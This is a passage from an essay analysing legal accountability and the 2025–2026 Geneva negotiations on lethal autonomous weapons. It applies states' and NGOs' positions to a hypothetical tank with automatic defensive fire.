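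The villager's death is harder still to prosecute, because nobody decided to fire that shot. The commander switched on automatic mode without any particular drone in mind. If the interceptor injures the infantry, that normally isn't a war crime, and military law would have to deal with it.

Amoroso and Tamburrini call this an accountability gap. Commanders, programmers, manufacturers and the officials who reviewed the weapon can each point to their limited role and to the machine's unpredictable behaviour, and a court may find that none of them had the required state of mind. The gap can also arise when a person decides to fire, as it did with Iran Air flight 655, where nobody stood trial. Automation widens the gap for the interception, but much less for return fire, where a court can at least examine a person's reasons.

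Command responsibility makes superiors liable for crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. It requires a crime by a subordinate, and a machine can't commit one, so the battalion commander isn't liable on this ground for what the subsystem does by itself. The doctrine would apply if tank crews were knowingly firing into occupied houses and the battalion commander let it continue. A superior who orders automatic mode in a crowded street, knowing that it will kill civilians, can be liable for giving that order.

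Programmers and testers are further from the shot. The engineer who set the software's penalty for firing towards a village had no particular village in mind and may have set it in peacetime. A tester who concealed that the interceptor injures people at 30 m would deserve more blame than a commander who believed the manual, but the likely charge would be fraud or negligence. Civil claims also face obstacles. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an American appeals court dismissed a case that relatives of people killed on flight 655 had brought against the government and companies involved in building the Aegis system.

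State responsibility doesn't generally depend on anyone's guilty mind. A state answers for what its armed forces do, including with automatic weapons, and must make good the harm if it breaks international law. If the crew took every feasible precaution and still hit the wrong house, the state may not have broken the law and may owe the family nothing under it. Some states pay without accepting legal liability, as the United States did when it agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million for the Iranians killed on flight 655.

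The shooting down of Flight 752 led to proceedings against both individuals and a state. In 2023 an Iranian court convicted ten members of the armed forces and gave the longest sentence to the commander of the launcher. That year Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom took Iran to the International Court of Justice. A claim against a state can cover decisions that the launcher commander's conviction does not, such as leaving the airport open.

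In its *Statement on Box V*, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots told diplomats in March 2026 that responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. That seems right about criminal guilt, which is hard to establish if nobody understood what the weapon would do. The claim goes too far if it includes states, which can be responsible precisely because they fielded a weapon their soldiers couldn't control.

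### The text that states agreed in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Between 2024 and 2026, its expert group met formally for 30 days to discuss possible rules for lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. The group had to agree by consensus, so any state could block a proposed text.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (draft of 18 December 2025) covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if a person set the target's parameters. It therefore rejects the use of British officials' 2013 argument to show that setting parameters makes a weapon less autonomous. It leaves open whether setting them well could amount to enough control.

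The draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways to provide it:

- A person assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethical considerations.
- The people responsible can anticipate and control the effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The system can't significantly change the mission's parameters without a person.
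- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can disable or destroy itself.
- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Delegates had agreed to "stop the clock" that evening, and Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. Transcripts such as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) record the last week's arguments. Speech-recognition software produced these transcripts, which aren't official records, so individual words may be wrong.

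In September the key phrase changed from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Israel had objected that the old wording encouraged a reading of continuous human control over the weapon's operation. It wanted judgement exercised through design, settings and planning to count. Britain also preferred the new order, arguing that human control is only one part of the control that keeps a weapon lawful. Greece, Panama and Canada preferred the old phrase but were willing to accept the new one.

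In the old phrase, "human" most naturally applies to both nouns, which implies that the control itself must be human. In the new one, a mechanical limit, such as a gun that can't point at the infantry, can count as control by itself if it is based on human judgment. Such a limit may protect the infantry better than a tired commander would, but the new wording could also let a state describe almost any setting as control.

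Singapore used air defence to oppose another proposal, under which people would "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". Its delegate said that when threats arrive within seconds, a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully. This is true of the rocket but less convincing for the drones, since the crew have 12 seconds before the gun must start turning. The Red Cross told the same meeting that the law doesn't necessarily require direct human control over the weapon, but does require people to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. The commander could do this by controlling who is standing near the interceptor, even without being able to control it in flight.

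Before the adoption, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read out the group's understanding that its definition depends on what a system is capable of doing, according to a United Nations transcript. The group had considered proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function and hadn't adopted them. Calling the tank's subsystem "defensive" therefore doesn't remove it from the definition.

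He also distinguished a "specific group of targets" that people have chosen, such as a particular formation, from a category of targets within which the system chooses. This is close to the American distinction, so firing at drones the commander has marked seems to fall outside the definition, while firing automatically at any approaching drone seems to fall inside it.

### What the final report left out

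Human Rights Watch credits the final report with affirming that complying with the law requires human control and judgment, but calls the report "significantly watered down". The organisation blames states including Russia and the United States for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. Several of the deletions would matter for this tank.

The December draft applied its requirements to design and development as well as use, but the final report's requirements do not mention those earlier stages. Engineers make some of the most important decisions about the interception during design, such as how much weight to give a villager's safety and what counts as a hostile drone. An army must still use the resulting weapon lawfully, but the final report no longer directs anyone to examine the engineers' choices while they are easy to change.

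The draft also no longer refers to ethical considerations. That reference was one of the few places where the draft could have covered friendly infantry, whom the legal rules on precautions in attack leave out.

According to Human Rights Watch, the report also narrows the applicable law from all international law to international humanitarian law, the law of war, though the chair's own summary refers to international law applicable in armed conflict. Either version makes little difference to a tank in battle, but the wording could matter if police later bought the same gun.

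The fourth deletion removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Those words weren't in the December draft. A later version added them, and the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had called the requirements essential in August. Another United Nations transcript shows that on 3 September the chair was still trying to save the paragraph by explaining the terms more fully, because some delegations didn't regard them as agreed terms in the law of war. The report still requires that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects, according to the chair's later presentation in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A commander could reasonably argue that nobody can understand the effects of an unpredictable interceptor, but the deletion makes that conclusion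 easier to resist.

### The Review Conference and the main positions

The report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, 70 of them among the convention's 128 parties. By the middle of the conference the number had risen to 98, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The convention decides by consensus, so a majority wasn't enough.

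The conference gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that the possibility of a binding instrument "is still open". The UN Secretary-General had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The article also reports that the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and that the director of Stop Killer Robots warned that the delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk".

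The extra time won't settle much unless the main positions change. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose the forms and methods. At a preparatory meeting for the conference, its delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. The United States also considers existing law sufficient, and its policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment".

Hours before the expert group adopted its report, Türkiye's delegate said for the record that Türkiye accepted the text on the understanding that it doesn't rule out autonomous functions within limits that a person has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". The tank's defensive subsystem fits this description almost exactly. The delegate added that the text doesn't require constant direct control and shouldn't become a step towards a binding treaty.

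The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants two additions. One would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons wouldn't risk attacking civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers, and it fears they would spread to policing, armed groups and criminals. The other addition would allow autonomous weapons to target only objects that are "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks and warships. The December draft had limited targets to military objects, but that limit was gone by July. Stop Killer Robots also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as any that people can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest.

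None of them has ruled on a tank like this one, so the table applies their general positions to it.

| Position | Automatic fire at the rocket | Automatic fire at approaching drones | Return fire that the commander approves | Automatic return fire at the shooter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Allowed, exempt from senior review | Probably the same | Allowed | Only after senior review |
| Russia | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if existing law permits it |
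| Türkiye | Allowed as self-protection | Allowed within limits set earlier | Allowed | Unclear, since a state might call it self-protection |
| ICRC | Allowed, with limits on its effects | Only at drones that are military by nature | Allowed under the ordinary rules on attack | Banned |
| Stop Killer Robots | Probably allowed if the crew can control its effects | Doubtful if the crew can't tell whose drone it is | Allowed if the commander understands enough to decide | Banned |

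All five positions would probably allow the interceptor to stop the rocket. They differ most on the last column, because two would forbid what the other three might permit. But most of the practical difficulty is in the drone column.

### Objects with people nearby

A rocket in flight is military by nature, but a small drone may not be. Many of the drones that attack tanks are commercial quadcopters with an explosive attached, and the same model may be carrying a journalist's camera. The ICRC prefers targets that are military by nature because something that is military only through its use can return to civilian use before the weapon strikes. Its example is a bus that briefly carried soldiers. A quadcopter with a charge attached is arguably a weapon by nature, but the subsystem would have to detect the charge. If it can detect only the quadcopter, a strict reading of the ICRC's position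 would leave the crew to decide about each one. They may have time to do that for two drones, but they won't for twenty.

The limit doesn't by itself protect people close to a legitimate object. Tanks and rocket launchers are both military objects by nature, but a tank usually has a crew inside and a launcher usually has someone holding it. An engineer could give the remote weapon station a target profile called "launcher", let it fire automatically at the building, and claim that it targets only objects. The ICRC's ban would probably prohibit this, since a profile of a launcher on someone's shoulder represents a person. But the ICRC would need to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to a crewed tank, which it lists among suitable targets.

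Villagers under the path of the gun's bullets depend mostly on the rules about effects. The number of engagements matters to them because the risk of injury accumulates. Suppose each burst fired at a drone over the village has a 1 in 20 chance of injuring someone. A commander might accept that risk to save the tank, but a single decision to switch the subsystem on could let it fire 10 bursts. The chance that at least one person is hurt would then be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A limit of three bursts would keep the chance to about 14% before the commander had to decide again.

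The December draft included that kind of limit. By the last week of negotiations, the text no longer mentioned the number of engagements, and the Red Cross, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt were asking the chair to restore the reference. For this tank, a cap would have to apply to the gun and not the interceptor, because a crew that had used up its permitted interceptions would be defenceless against the next rocket.
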